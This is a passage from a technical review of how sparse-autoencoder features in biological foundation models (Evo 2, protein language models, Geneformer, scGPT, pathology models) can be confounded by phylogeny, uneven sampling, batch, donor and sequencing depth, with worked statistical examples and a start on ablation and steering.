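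An independent replication, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), found much weaker correlations with 2,458 species. The 10-dimensional projection reached 0.504, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. Distance along the curved surface on which the species lie had a correlation of 0.379 with evolutionary distance, compared with Goodfire's 0.78. The replicators had four and a half days and one GPU, and they suspect that their species, which came from three arbitrary chunks of Evo 2's training data, covered the tree less evenly. They also thought that Goodfire's 0.98 came from held-out clades and so was not comparable with theirs, but Goodfire describes it as a training-set result, which makes the gap harder to dismiss. The finding that Evo 2 represents relatedness seems fairly secure, but the strength of the correlation evidently depends on the species chosen.

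The replicators also note that in one stage of Evo 2's training, the data included taxonomic tags listing the organism's domain, phylum and lower ranks, inserted about every 131,000 letters. Some of Evo 2's knowledge of the evolutionary tree may therefore come from those tags rather than from the DNA sequences alone.

Protein models don't take codons as input, but their representations also contain information about the source of a sequence. In *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists*, Hallee, Peleg and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the representations of several protein models and tested them on proteins at most 40% similar to the training proteins. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.97 for the domain of life (archaea, bacteria or eukaryotes), 0.49 for the phylum and 0.18 for the exact species among 618. Telling whether two proteins came from the same species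 was much easier, with an F1 of up to 0.87. Controls without pretraining exceeded 0.7 on that task, so much of the signal is in fairly basic properties of the sequence.

These experiments used averages and classifiers rather than SAE features. Goodfire notes that SAEs do not capture such curved, continuous structures well. An SAE would probably have to split the tree of life into groups of related species, with one feature for each group. An atlas could then list dozens of unmatched features that all encode position in the same tree.

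### Uneven sampling of the tree of life

The choice of which organisms to sequence partly determines which branches get their own features. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* notes that public databases over-represent model organisms, pathogens and human-related sequences, and *Approaching Optimal pH Enzyme Prediction with Large Language Models* reports that UniProt contains twice as many bacterial sequences as eukaryotic ones. Goodfire, by contrast, trained Evo 2's SAE on an even mix of eukaryotic and prokaryotic genomes to find both general features and features specific to one domain, and a different mix would probably have produced a different dictionary.

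The effect of this imbalance is best documented for likelihoods, the probabilities that a protein model assigns to whole sequences. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* (Ding and Steinhardt, 2024) found that these models systematically assign higher likelihoods to proteins from some species, whatever the protein. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species explained 26% to 69% of the variance in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein.

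To relate the bias to the databases, Ding and Steinhardt could not simply count each species' sequences, since a rarely sequenced ape benefits from the many human sequences that resemble its own. Their method adds up the counts for all species and gives close relatives more weight. If the overlap between two species' proteins decays exponentially with time, as a constant mutation rate roughly implies, the effective count for species $i$ is

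$$\tilde{n}_i = \sum_j n_j\, e^{-\alpha\, d(i,j)}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of sequences from species $j$, $d(i,j)$ is the time since the two species had a common ancestor, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the overlap fades. A species with 100 sequences of its own and one relative with 10,000, at a weight of 0.5, has an effective count of 5,100. In a public comment on the preprint, a reader noted that this adjustment explained substantially more of the bias, and wondered whether it would explain still more if it allowed mutation rates to vary.

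Protein designers often use likelihood as a stand-in for how well a protein works. Ding and Steinhardt found that, because of the bias, this can hinder the design of heat-stable proteins. Organisms from hot springs are rare in the databases, so raising the likelihood of one of their proteins tends to make it more like the proteins of common species, which mostly live at moderate temperatures. For the same reason, a feature that tracks likelihood could look like a feature for cold adaptation.

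Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) computed Evo 2's likelihood for every human gene and found that the likelihood rises with the gene's age. Arcadia's researchers suggest that this is because older genes have spread to more species and therefore appear more often in the training data. That is plausible, but many old genes also have essential functions and change slowly, which would make them easier to predict even in a balanced dataset.

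Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, found a dominant direction in ESM models that orders sequences by how natural they appear to the model. Familiar cellular proteins are at one end, shuffled and random sequences are at the other, and viral proteins, which are under-represented in the training data, lie in between. A feature along this direction could separate viral from cellular proteins without detecting anything specifically viral. Comparing a feature's activity with the model's perplexity would help to identify such a feature. However, perplexity does not fully explain the difference between viral and cellular proteins, because Bigot and colleagues could still distinguish viral proteins with a linear classifier after accounting for perplexity and simple sequence properties.

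Statistical models of protein families had the same problem before language models did. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) notes that clustered sampling of species creates correlations between residues that are unrelated to function. It partly corrects for this by giving less weight to sequences with many close relatives in the dataset. In the usual version of this weighting, a sequence with 99 near-duplicates counts as one hundredth of a sequence. Someone training an SAE could weight its inputs in the same way, which would make the SAE less likely to learn features specific to a heavily sequenced genus.

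However, it would not make the remaining sequences independent. Arcadia's researchers estimated that the ratio of effective to actual sequences in protein families from the Ensembl database averaged 0.41. At that ratio, a family of 1,000 proteins holds about as much variety as 410 independent ones. They also found that filtering by similarity barely affected some families and rapidly shrank others, so no single threshold has the same effect on every family.

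### Comparing species and proteins

The most direct test for a species feature is to compare the same protein in different species with different proteins from the same species. A feature for a kinase's active site should be active on that kinase in yeast, mouse and human and inactive on most other mouse proteins. A mouse feature would do the reverse. With a table of many proteins and species, the researcher can split the feature's activity into

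$$z_{ps} = m + a_p + b_s + e_{ps}$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is the effect of protein $p$, $b_s$ is the effect of species $s$, and $e_{ps}$ is whatever remains. If $b_s$ accounts for most of the variance, the feature mainly tracks the species. This needs proteins with clear counterparts in many species, and a feature that is active only in one clade's version of one protein will end up mostly in $e_{ps}$.

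Properties of a whole organism, such as heat tolerance, require a different comparison. The invented example below has eight species in two clades of four. Within each clade, species 1 and 2 are each other's closest relatives, as are species 3 and 4.

| Species | Clade A: best growth temperature | Clade A: feature activity | Clade B: best growth temperature | Clade B: feature activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
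| 1 | 70 °C | 0.8 | 25 °C | 0.2 |
| 2 | 75 °C | 0.9 | 30 °C | 0.1 |
| 3 | 80 °C | 0.9 | 35 °C | 0.1 |
| 4 | 85 °C | 0.8 | 40 °C | 0.2 |

Across all eight species, the feature's correlation with temperature is 0.96, and an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.00015. Within each clade, the correlation is exactly zero. The feature distinguishes clade A from clade B, and temperature happens to differ between them. Many other traits would also differ, such as cell-wall chemistry or the preferred codon for leucine, and the feature would correlate with all of them.

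The ordinary test fails because it treats the eight species as independent observations. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein described this problem in 1985, and Arcadia Science applies his argument to foundation models. If two ancestors each give rise to 100 identical species, a study of all 200 has an effective sample size of two. Felsenstein's solution, independent contrasts, compares differences between relatives instead of the species' raw values. Eight species give seven contrasts. The warmer species has the higher activity in two of the four closest pairs and the lower activity in the other two. The two contrasts between pairs within a clade show no difference in activity. Only the contrast between the two clades links the feature to heat, and a single evolutionary split is very weak evidence.

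Holding out a clade leads to the same conclusion. A line fitted to clade B alone is flat, so it predicts 32.5 °C for every species in clade A, whose average is 77.5 °C. With dozens of clades, a researcher can hold out each one in turn and check whether the relationship between feature and property still holds there. Large, old groups are better to hold out than small ones, because a small group's close relatives remain in the data used for fitting. This procedure tests only the relationship, not the foundation model, which has usually been trained on all of those clades. To test whether the feature itself depends on a clade being in the model's training data, a researcher would have to retrain it without that clade.

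Hallee and colleagues provide the best example of a within-species test on real data, although they tested classifiers that predict whether two proteins interact, rather than SAE features. Almost all interactions recorded in databases are between proteins of the same species, while researchers usually create the negative examples by pairing proteins at random. In the BioGRID database, only about 31% of random pairs came from the same species. A classifier that perfectly detected whether two proteins shared a species, and used no other information, would therefore be right about 85% of the time, with a Matthews correlation of 0.73.

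Classifiers trained in the usual way averaged 0.71, suspiciously close to that figure. When Hallee and colleagues drew all the negative pairs from within one species, the average fell to 0.39. On a shared test set of only same-species pairs, the usual classifiers scored 0.23 and those trained on same-species pairs 0.34. So the usual classifiers had learned something about interactions, but much of their apparent success came from recognizing species.

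The same check suits features that mark positions in a genome. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays Evo 2's features on 100 bacterial genomes and ranks them by how accurately they match known genomic concepts. A score pooled over genomes can hide large differences between them, as it did for the prophage feature that worked cleanly in some bacteria and poorly in others. Reporting F1 separately for each genome would reveal these differences. *LAMBDA* partly corrects for differences in baseline by standardizing a model's scores within each genome before looking for prophages. Together with smoothing and filtering, this reduced false positives for every model in the benchmark.

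A feature can fail the within-clade test and still be connected to the property. Heat tolerance may have evolved only once, in the ancestor of clade A, through a change that all its descendants kept. A feature for that change would be active throughout the clade and would look the same as the one in the table. Temperatures within a clade may also vary too little to reveal a relationship. If heat tolerance evolved only once, adding species from the same two clades would not help much. The researcher would need other lineages that adapted to heat independently, or an experiment on the protein itself.

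### Phylogeny as something worth representing

Many biologists would object to calling any of this an artifact, because ancestry is among the most important facts about an organism and a model that recovers it from raw DNA has learned real biology. Goodfire makes the same argument about sequence composition. Codon usage is related to how quickly a cell can make its gene products, which matters for fast-growing species, and GC content may reflect how the cell repairs its DNA. Inferring the species is also a sensible way to predict DNA, because a model that recognizes the organism from the first few thousand letters can adjust its predictions for the rest.

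Correcting for ancestry can help with other tasks, but ancestry is not itself an error. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* cites work by Pugh and colleagues in which accounting for phylogeny improved predictions of the effects of mutations. It also proposes comparing a tree built from a protein family's sequences with one built from the model's representations. Ancestry is the baseline in this comparison, and places where the trees differ may indicate a change in function.

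As with repeats, the objection is right about the feature, but it doesn't justify inferring a function from the feature. Hallee and colleagues give the example of enzyme classes, the standard categories for the reactions that enzymes catalyse. If a class occurs in only one taxonomic family, a classifier can score well by recognizing the family. A feature that detects the family could likewise match the enzyme class if the test set contains few of the family's other proteins. Anyone who used that feature to search for new enzymes would mostly find unrelated proteins from the same organisms.

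Much of this confusion is avoidable, because Swiss-Prot lists the source organism of every protein. If researchers included species, genus and phylum among the annotations they test, many features that now count as unmatched might match a taxonomic label. Those labels would not resolve cases where a function and a clade coincide in nearly every available genome. Genes that have moved between distantly related bacteria are especially useful in these cases. A feature for the function should be active on the gene in both its old and new hosts, while a feature for the original clade should become less active as the gene takes on the composition of its new genome.

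## Donor, batch and sequencing depth: comparing features with cell metadata

Single-cell atlases usually record each cell's donor, tissue and laboratory. A researcher can compare a feature with these labels, much as one would compare a protein feature with species. The comparison is difficult to interpret because the labels overlap with each other and with the biology. For example, patients and healthy controls are different people, and laboratories often process their samples on different days.

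### From a cell to a count

In the most common method, a laboratory breaks tissue into loose cells, and a device traps each cell in a droplet with a bead. The bead carries short strands of DNA that capture RNA from the cell. The strands on a bead share a barcode, and each also has its own random tag. The laboratory copies and sequences the captured RNA. Software then uses the barcode to assign each molecule to a cell, and the tag to avoid counting copies of the same molecule twice. The result is a count for every gene in every cell.

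| Source of variation | Effect on the counts | What a feature for it could resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Sex-linked, immune and other genes differ between people | A disease signature |
| Laboratory | Heat and enzymes used to separate the cells switch on stress genes | An activated cell state |
| Chemistry | Different kits capture some genes more efficiently than others | A cell type found by only some laboratories |
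| Sequencing depth | Weakly expressed genes are missing from shallow cells | A small or inactive cell |
| Damaged cells | RNA leaks out of the cell, but mitochondrial RNA tends to stay | High energy demand |
| Stray RNA | RNA from broken cells gets into other cells' droplets | A cell with markers of two cell types |

Li, Lücken and colleagues define batch effects as technical variability in how laboratories generate data, and describe them as an obstacle to comparing datasets. A donor label, by contrast, mixes technical effects with real differences between people (*scTrilemma*, 2026).

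Sequencing depth, here the number of molecules counted per cell, varies widely within a single experiment. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the standard correction, which divides each cell's counts by a size factor for that cell and then usually takes logarithms. This puts the cells on the same scale but cannot restore genes that the sequencing missed, because a count of zero stays zero. If a gene makes up one in 10,000 of a cell's RNA molecules, counting 10,000 molecules gives a 63% chance ($1 - e^{-1}$) of seeing it at least once, and counting 2,500 gives a 22% chance.

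### How depth reaches the model

Geneformer reads only the genes detected in a cell, so sequencing depth largely determines the length of its input. The 2,000 K562 cells in Kendiukhov's main Geneformer dataset yielded 4,056,351 gene tokens, an average of 2,028 per cell. A cell with twice as many detected genes supplies twice as many tokens to the SAE, so deeply sequenced cells have more influence on which features the SAE learns.

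Depth also affects gene order. In a shallow cell, most detected genes have a count of one, so their order depends only on the corpus medians that Geneformer divides by, which are the same for every cell. Shared genes therefore appear in much the same order in shallow cells of quite different types, and an SAE could learn a feature for that order.

scGPT sorts a cell's expression values into 50 bins, according to *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, a 2025 paper in *Genome Biology*. A cell whose highest count is 5 has only five distinct values above zero, so most of its bins stay empty. scGPT also reads a limited number of genes. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, gave it the 1,200 most variable genes in each dataset, so the choice of dataset partly determined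 what its features could respond to. *Project overview* (2026), a blog about SAEs for the single-cell model AIDO.Cell, argues for models that read all 19,000 or so human genes for this reason. It also notes that scFoundation, another single-cell model, skips genes with a count of zero, which again ties the length of the input to depth.

Downsampling can test whether a feature responds to sequencing depth. The researcher takes a deeply sequenced cell, keeps each counted molecule with a probability of one half, and gives the model both versions. The cell and its donor are the same, so any change in the feature comes from depth. Correlating each feature with the total count per cell, separately within each cell type, doesn't isolate depth in this way, because total counts also depend on biology. Large or dividing cells, for example, have more RNA.

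*A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* (2026) used downsampling to compare whole models. The study reduced the counts of cells from a cystic fibrosis atlas, reprocessed them for scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer and its own model, and labelled each cell by its 20 nearest neighbours among cells with full counts. The new model performed well when genes were missing but was more sensitive to depth. The study did not examine individual features, but the same procedure would work for them.

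A drop in a feature's activity after downsampling is ambiguous, because a T-cell feature may also weaken when half of its marker molecules are removed. A feature that becomes more active in many cell types is a better candidate for an artifact, since downsampling only removes molecules. With a TopK SAE, however, some features become active because others have dropped out of the top $k$, so a consistent increase across many cells is stronger evidence.

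A feature can also correlate with both depth and biology, and then the useful question is how much it adds to what depth alone would predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses this for scGPT's activations. It models the normalized count of gene $g$ in cell $i$ as having the variance

$$\lambda_g\left(\frac{1}{d_{gi}} + b_g\right)$$

where $\lambda_g$ is the gene's average expression, $d_{gi}$ is the sequencing depth and $b_g$ is its overdispersion, the variation between cells that remains after accounting for technical noise. The paper tests how well a simple predictor can recover overdispersion from scGPT's activations. It compares the score with a floor, which is what the depths alone would allow, and a ceiling, which is what the full counts would allow. The result is the share of the available improvement that the activations achieve:

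$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

With a floor of 0.70 and a ceiling of 0.95, a score of 0.80 is only 40% of the possible improvement. On four real datasets, the raw scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 and the adjusted scores from 0.28 to 0.57. scGPT therefore represents some biological variation beyond depth, but only part of what the counts contain. A feature's correlation with a biological property should also be compared with a similar floor.

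### Batch effects in Geneformer and scGPT

*Zero-shot evaluation* tested how strongly batch affects the cell embeddings (vectors that represent whole cells) that Geneformer and scGPT produce without further training. It used five datasets from tissues and technologies similar to those in the models' training data. One combined pancreas cells from five sources. Both models could place cells from different experiments together when the experiments used the same technique, but generally not when the techniques differed. Geneformer's embeddings retained little visible information about cell type, and their clusters mostly reflected batch.

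On every dataset, batch explained a larger share of the variance in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data. Selecting the 2,000 most variable genes gave better batch-mixing scores than either Geneformer or scGPT. Harmony and scVI, two established methods for combining datasets, beat scGPT where the batches differed only technically. scGPT beat Harmony on one dataset and scVI on another, where the batches also differed by donor, but its training data had included both datasets.

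These results concern an early, six-layer version of Geneformer, while Kendiukhov's SAEs were trained on a larger, more recent one. But the SAE loss favours high-variance directions, so we should still expect batch features in any model where batch has this much influence.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (ICLR 2026) found features for both biological and technical signals in SAEs trained on scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. These features appeared even in pretrained models. The three models encoded the signals differently, depending on their architecture and training.

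A 2025 preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, which covered only scGPT and scFoundation, also found that many features contained information about cell types in several studies but often failed to unify it into one general representation. Suppose five studies contribute equal numbers of T cells, and the SAE learns a separate feature for each study's T cells. Each feature is active on 90% of the T cells in its own study and on nothing else. Its precision for the label "T cell" is perfect, but its recall is 0.18, so its F1 is 0.31. With an F1 cut-off of 0.5, an atlas would list all five features as unmatched, even though T cells are a well-known cell type.

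### Removing technical features

The same researchers intervened on SAE features and report that this reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the core biological signal. The preprint describes the features as "causally related" to the model's behaviour, while the ICLR abstract uses the more cautious "functionally related". Neither abstract specifies the technical variables or how much biological signal the intervention removed. The amount removed matters because a feature that separates two batches may also help separate two cell types.

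Technical features are easier to recognize in pathology models, which process microscope images of tissue, because a person can look at the images. In *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on 665,090 images of breast, lung and prostate tissue. Some features were active on red blood cells or poorly differentiated cancer, and others on blur, sectioning damage, red stain and surgical ink. A biologist who sees blue ink in the images where a feature is most active knows at once that the feature is an artifact, which is rarely as obvious from a list of the 20 most active genes.

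Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, developed a way to find such features automatically. They had 8,141 prostate samples, each scanned under two protocols, and trained an SAE with 3,840 features on the activations of a pathology model. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the features which protocol had produced an image. Since every sample was scanned under both protocols, differences between patients could not help the classifier. They ranked the features by their weight in this classifier, set the highest-ranked ones to zero, and trained a second classifier on images from one protocol to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

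They measured the result partly by looking at each image's nearest neighbours in the SAE's feature space. Let $\bar{y}$ be the average share of neighbours with the same outcome and $\bar{d}$ the average share from the same protocol. With two equally common outcomes and two protocols, chance is 0.5 for both, and their index is

$$\frac{\bar{y} - 0.5}{0.5} - \frac{\bar{d} - 0.5}{0.5}$$

If 60% of neighbours share the outcome and 90% share the protocol, the index is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the protocol has more influence than the disease. Masking the features raised the index and improved predictions on images from other protocols. The best number of features to mask depended on whether the test images came from a protocol used in training or a new one. This suggests some masked features also helped predict relapse, which fits Witte and colleagues' conclusion that the SAE only partially separates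 biological from technical information.

If ten features all track the scanner, the classifier may give most of the weight to one and leave near zero the others, which then rank low. The ranking also finds only features that differ between the two chosen protocols, so it might miss one that responds to the thickness of the tissue slice.

### Labelling features by donor, tissue and cell type

Claye and colleagues have published the most detailed comparison of single-cell features with metadata. They trained TopK SAEs on scGPT and scVI cell embeddings from two immune cell atlases, Tabula Sapiens Immune (592,317 cells from 28 donors) and the Cross-tissue Immune Cell Atlas (329,762 cells from 12 donors). They called a feature specific to a donor, tissue or cell type if at least 70% of the cells that activated it shared that label. Many features were specific to a cell type.

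The 70% rule is simple, but how strict it is depends on how common the label is. If a donor supplies a fraction $\pi$ of the cells, and a feature is $r$ times as likely to be active in that donor's cells as in other cells, the donor's share of the active cells is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + 1 - \pi}$$

With 28 donors who contribute equally, $r$ must be at least 63 for this share to reach 70%, while with 12 donors, 26 is enough. A feature that is ten times as active in one donor as in the others would therefore be classified as free of donor effects in either atlas. So would a feature that tracks a chemistry used on half of the donors. If it were active in all the cells of 14 donors, each would account for only 7% of its active cells. A researcher would need chemistry labels to find that feature.

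Conversely, a donor feature can be mistaken for a colon feature if most of an atlas's colon cells came from one person. It is better to compare how often a feature is active in different donors *within* one cell type and tissue, and to report every label that fits.

Claye and colleagues also wanted to know which genes make a feature active. They took the ten cells with the highest activity and, for each one, the three most similar cells in which the feature was inactive. They then replaced the expression of one gene at a time with its value in the inactive cell:

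$$a_g = z_j(x) - z_j(x_{g \leftarrow x'})$$

Here $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, $x$ is the active cell, $x'$ is the inactive one, and the arrow marks the replaced gene. A large $a_g$ means that the feature depends on gene $g$. Replacing genes in order of $a_g$ reduced the features' activity faster than replacing the genes whose expression differed most between active and inactive cells. The method therefore filters out genes that merely correlate with the feature.

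The attribution does not explain why those genes differ between the cells. A batch feature is active in nearly every cell of its batch, so the most similar inactive cells will mostly come from another batch. The attribution then correctly returns the genes that the two batches capture differently. Requiring the active and inactive cells to come from the same donor and batch would prevent this. If a feature has hardly any inactive cells within its batch, that already strongly suggests it is a batch feature.

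Nearly half of the features could not be interpreted by either an immunologist, who rated 20 randomly chosen features from each model, or an automated comparison with Gene Ontology. Claye and colleagues suggest that gaps in biological knowledge may explain some of these. Others may represent well-known processes but go unmatched because the model received so few of their genes. On average, a biological process in Gene Ontology has 3.6 genes among the 1,200 that scGPT received, compared with 9.1 among scVI's 8,000.

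### Comparing two atlases

Training an SAE on cells from another laboratory is a good way to remove features that depend on one laboratory's batches. Claye and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the two atlases and paired their features with the Hungarian algorithm. Some pairs were very similar and shared an interpretation. In one pair, the two features had none of their ten most important genes in common, but those genes came from the same gene family.

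scVI's features matched better than scGPT's. Claye and colleagues attribute the difference in how well the SAEs carried over to the other atlas to scGPT's inputs, because the two sets of 1,200 genes had only 250 in common. But scVI had its own problem, since only 3,896 of its 8,000 genes had a match in the Cross-tissue atlas.

Having fewer dimensions may also have raised scVI's similarities. Its embeddings have 50 dimensions and scGPT's have 512, and random directions are more alike in fewer dimensions. For most of their analysis, Claye and colleagues used dictionaries of 500 features for scVI and 5,000 for scGPT. For a random direction in 50 dimensions, the most similar of 500 others has a cosine similarity of about 0.4. In 512 dimensions, the most similar of 5,000 reaches only about 0.16. The two models' similarities should therefore be compared with different baselines.

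A feature with no match in the other atlas could be an artifact of one laboratory, but it could also depend on genes that the model received in only one atlas, or result from randomness in training. Retraining on the same atlas with a new seed would show how many features lack a match because of this randomness. A feature with a match is unlikely to track a particular donor or batch, but it could still track sequencing depth, damaged cells or ambient RNA, because these affect data from every laboratory.

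### Thousands of cells but only six donors

Suppose researchers have 5,000 cells from each of three patients and three healthy controls, and want to know whether a feature is more active in the disease. The feature's average activity is 0.42, 0.35 and 0.18 in the patients and 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12 in the controls. If its activity in individual cells has a standard deviation of 0.5, then in a test that treats all 30,000 cells as independent, the difference between the group means is almost 28 standard errors from zero.

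The cells are not independent, because those from one person share that person's genes, age, medication and sample preparation. If a fraction $\rho$ of the feature's variance lies between donors, $N$ cells in groups of $m$ per donor contain about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cells. With $\rho$ at 3%, roughly as in this example, the 30,000 cells are worth about 200. Doubling the number of cells per donor would hardly change that.

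A permutation test treats each donor as one observation. It assigns the label "patient" to three of the six donors in each of the 20 possible ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. This happens only with the real assignment and the one that swaps the patient at 0.18 for the control at 0.20, so the one-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Even if all three patients had higher values than all three controls, the p-value would be 0.05.

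| Donors in each group | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 |

A t-test on the six averages could give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming a normal distribution, which nobody can check with six values. A laboratory would need at least ten donors in each group to test all 4,608 features in one of Kendiukhov's Geneformer SAEs with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With fewer donors, it could choose a single feature in one cohort and test it in another.

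A small number of samples also limits the conclusions from a 2026 audit of EpiBERT, a model whose inputs are DNA sequence and measurements of which stretches are open to proteins. *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* looked for features that differ between laboratory-grown cell lines and tissue taken from the body. It compared six matched conditions from blood, liver and lymph, presumably a cell line and a tissue for each. According to a companion paper, *What Does a Chromatin Foundation Model Know About a Petri Dish?*, the number of significant features rose from 57 in an early layer to 215 in a late one. Setting such features to zero greatly changed the model's output. Steering them closed 11.2% of the gap between predictions for the two contexts, 4.5 times as much as a random intervention.

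With three pairs, a test that treats each pair as one observation cannot produce a p-value below 1/8, so the significant results must rely on many measurements within each sample, such as different regions of the genome. These results show that the features distinguish the six samples, but showing that they distinguish cultured cells from tissue in general would require more cell lines and tissues. The features also matched known biology, including the binding sites of liver regulators such as HNF4A, which is plausible if cultured liver cells lose some of their identity. However, liver tissue contains a mixture of cell types that a cell line lacks, and different laboratories may have processed the two.

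### Technical features that match known biology

Damaged cells provide the clearest example of a technical feature that matches a gene set. When a cell's membrane tears, much of its RNA leaks out, but RNA inside the mitochondria tends to stay, so the share of mitochondrial RNA rises. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes 13 proteins, all of which take part in oxidative phosphorylation, the main process by which cells produce energy.

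Suppose a feature for damaged cells has these 13 genes among its 20 most active, and the database has a set of 130 genes for oxidative phosphorylation. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about $10^{-24}$. The feature goes into the atlas as an energy-production feature, with one of the best scores in the dictionary.

Heart muscle cells naturally have a lot of mitochondrial RNA, so the researcher cannot discard every feature associated with it. Most of the proteins for oxidative phosphorylation come from genes in the nucleus, whose RNA is outside the mitochondria and leaks out when the cell is damaged. If a cell is producing more energy, RNA from those genes should usually increase too. If only RNA from the 13 mitochondrial protein-coding genes increases and the cell's total RNA count is low, damage is more likely.

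Stray RNA produces similar matches. In a sample with many burst red blood cells, haemoglobin RNA gets into droplets with other cells. A feature that detects that sample could match "oxygen transport" even though it is active in T cells. Empty droplets from the same sample can be used to check for this directly, because any RNA in them must be stray.

Sequencing depth can make a feature match a gene set through highly expressed genes. The genes detected in shallowly sequenced cells are mostly highly expressed, and many of them encode parts of the ribosome. Suppose a feature that activates on shallow cells draws its top 20 genes more or less at random from the 300 most expressed genes, 80 of which are ribosomal. About five of the 20 will then be ribosomal. The chance of drawing that many from a background of 20,000 genes is roughly one in 60 million, so the feature matches "translation". But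 five is about the number expected by chance when the background is the 300 highly expressed genes.

Kendiukhov's *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* describes 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests of scGPT and Geneformer across four cell types, some of which tested whether the models' attention reveals which genes regulate which others. It largely did not, mostly because trivial gene-level baselines already explained the signal. Such a baseline scores each gene on its own, for instance by its average expression, so it contains no information about regulation. The equivalent test for SAE features is to draw many random sets of 20 genes with the same average expression as the feature's top genes, and count how many of them also match a pathway.

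### When each condition has its own batch

All of these comparisons require some variation in batch within each condition. If a laboratory processes all its patients in March and all its controls in June, there is none. Suppose a feature's average activity is 0.8 in the patients and 0.3 in the controls. The difference of 0.5 is the sum of a disease effect $\beta$ and a batch effect $\gamma$:

$$\beta + \gamma = 0.5$$

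The data fit a disease effect of 0.5 with no batch effect just as well as a batch effect of 0.5 with no disease effect. More cells or donors would not help as long as they followed the same schedule. Batch-correction software cannot solve the problem either, because removing every difference between March and June also removes every difference between patients and controls.

Large public collections can have the same problem. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which supplied the images for Le and colleagues' SAE, holds samples from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognizes the site can therefore infer the cancer type without using the tumour's appearance. *Current Pathology Foundation Models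 are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) describes earlier work in which the representations of models trained on TCGA clustered by medical centre, so the concern is realistic. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) notes that supervised models that exploit such a shortcut can fail badly on new cases where the link between site and label no longer holds.

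An institution that contributed samples of several cancers has several codes, which a researcher can merge to compare different cancers from the same institution. A feature for the institution's staining will be about equally active in all of them. This comparison isn't possible for institutions that contributed only one cancer.

For single-cell data, the best remedy is to measure the same donors in both batches. *scTrilemma* used a similar design to isolate the effect of sequencing whole cells rather than nuclei. It compared the two methods within the same study, anatomical source, donor and cell type, so the method was the main remaining technical difference.

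In the patient and control example, the laboratory could thaw leftover material from some of the controls and process it alongside patient samples in a new batch. Suppose the patient samples still average 0.8 and the controls now average 0.7. The disease effect is then about 0.1, and the other 0.4 of the original difference came from the March and June batches being different. If the laboratory has no material left, it needs a new set of patients and controls, with both groups in every batch.

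## Ablation and steering: what interventions on features show

Most of the comparisons described so far leave the model as it is. Ablation and steering instead change a feature inside the model, by setting it to zero or by raising or lowering it. The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation:

$$x^* = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. Researchers often describe the results of such experiments as causal. But these are experiments on a model, so it is not obvious what they reveal about cells.

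### Causes in the model and causes in cells

Researchers use interventions to support three claims about a feature: that the model uses it, that it changes the output in a specific way, and that it corresponds to a cause in cells. Ablation and steering can test only the first two claims, and a batch feature can pass both tests.

Suppose a laboratory processes half of its cells with kit A, which detects a certain gene in 30% of cells, and half with kit B, which detects it in 60%. A model with a batch feature that identifies the kit from other genes can predict 30% for kit A cells and 60% for kit B cells. Without that feature, its best prediction is 45% for every cell.

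| Claim | Test | Result for the batch feature |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature | Ablate it | Predictions get worse for both kits |
| The feature changes the output in a specific way | Compare the affected genes with the rest | The changes are mostly in genes that the kits capture differently |
| The feature corresponds to a cause in cells | Change the cells | The interventions on the model do not test this |

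*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that adjusting technical features changed the models' outputs, so the models use those features. The EpiBERT features that distinguish cell lines from tissue passed both ablation and steering tests, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* describes them as causal, but they could equally well reflect how laboratories process the two kinds of sample. Likewise, Ali's ablations of binding-site features are evidence that the models use those features, but not that a protein binds at the sites.

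### Ablating 50 features in Geneformer

In his atlas of Geneformer, Kendiukhov ablated 50 richly annotated features at layer 11, using 200 cells for each. He encoded the layer's activations with the SAE, set one feature to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the model in place of the original activations. He then ran layers 12 to 17 and recorded the change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The specificity ratio compares "target" positions, which hold genes from the feature's annotated set, with all the others:

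$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\left|\overline{\Delta}_{\text{target}}\right|}{\left|\overline{\Delta}_{\text{other}}\right|}$$

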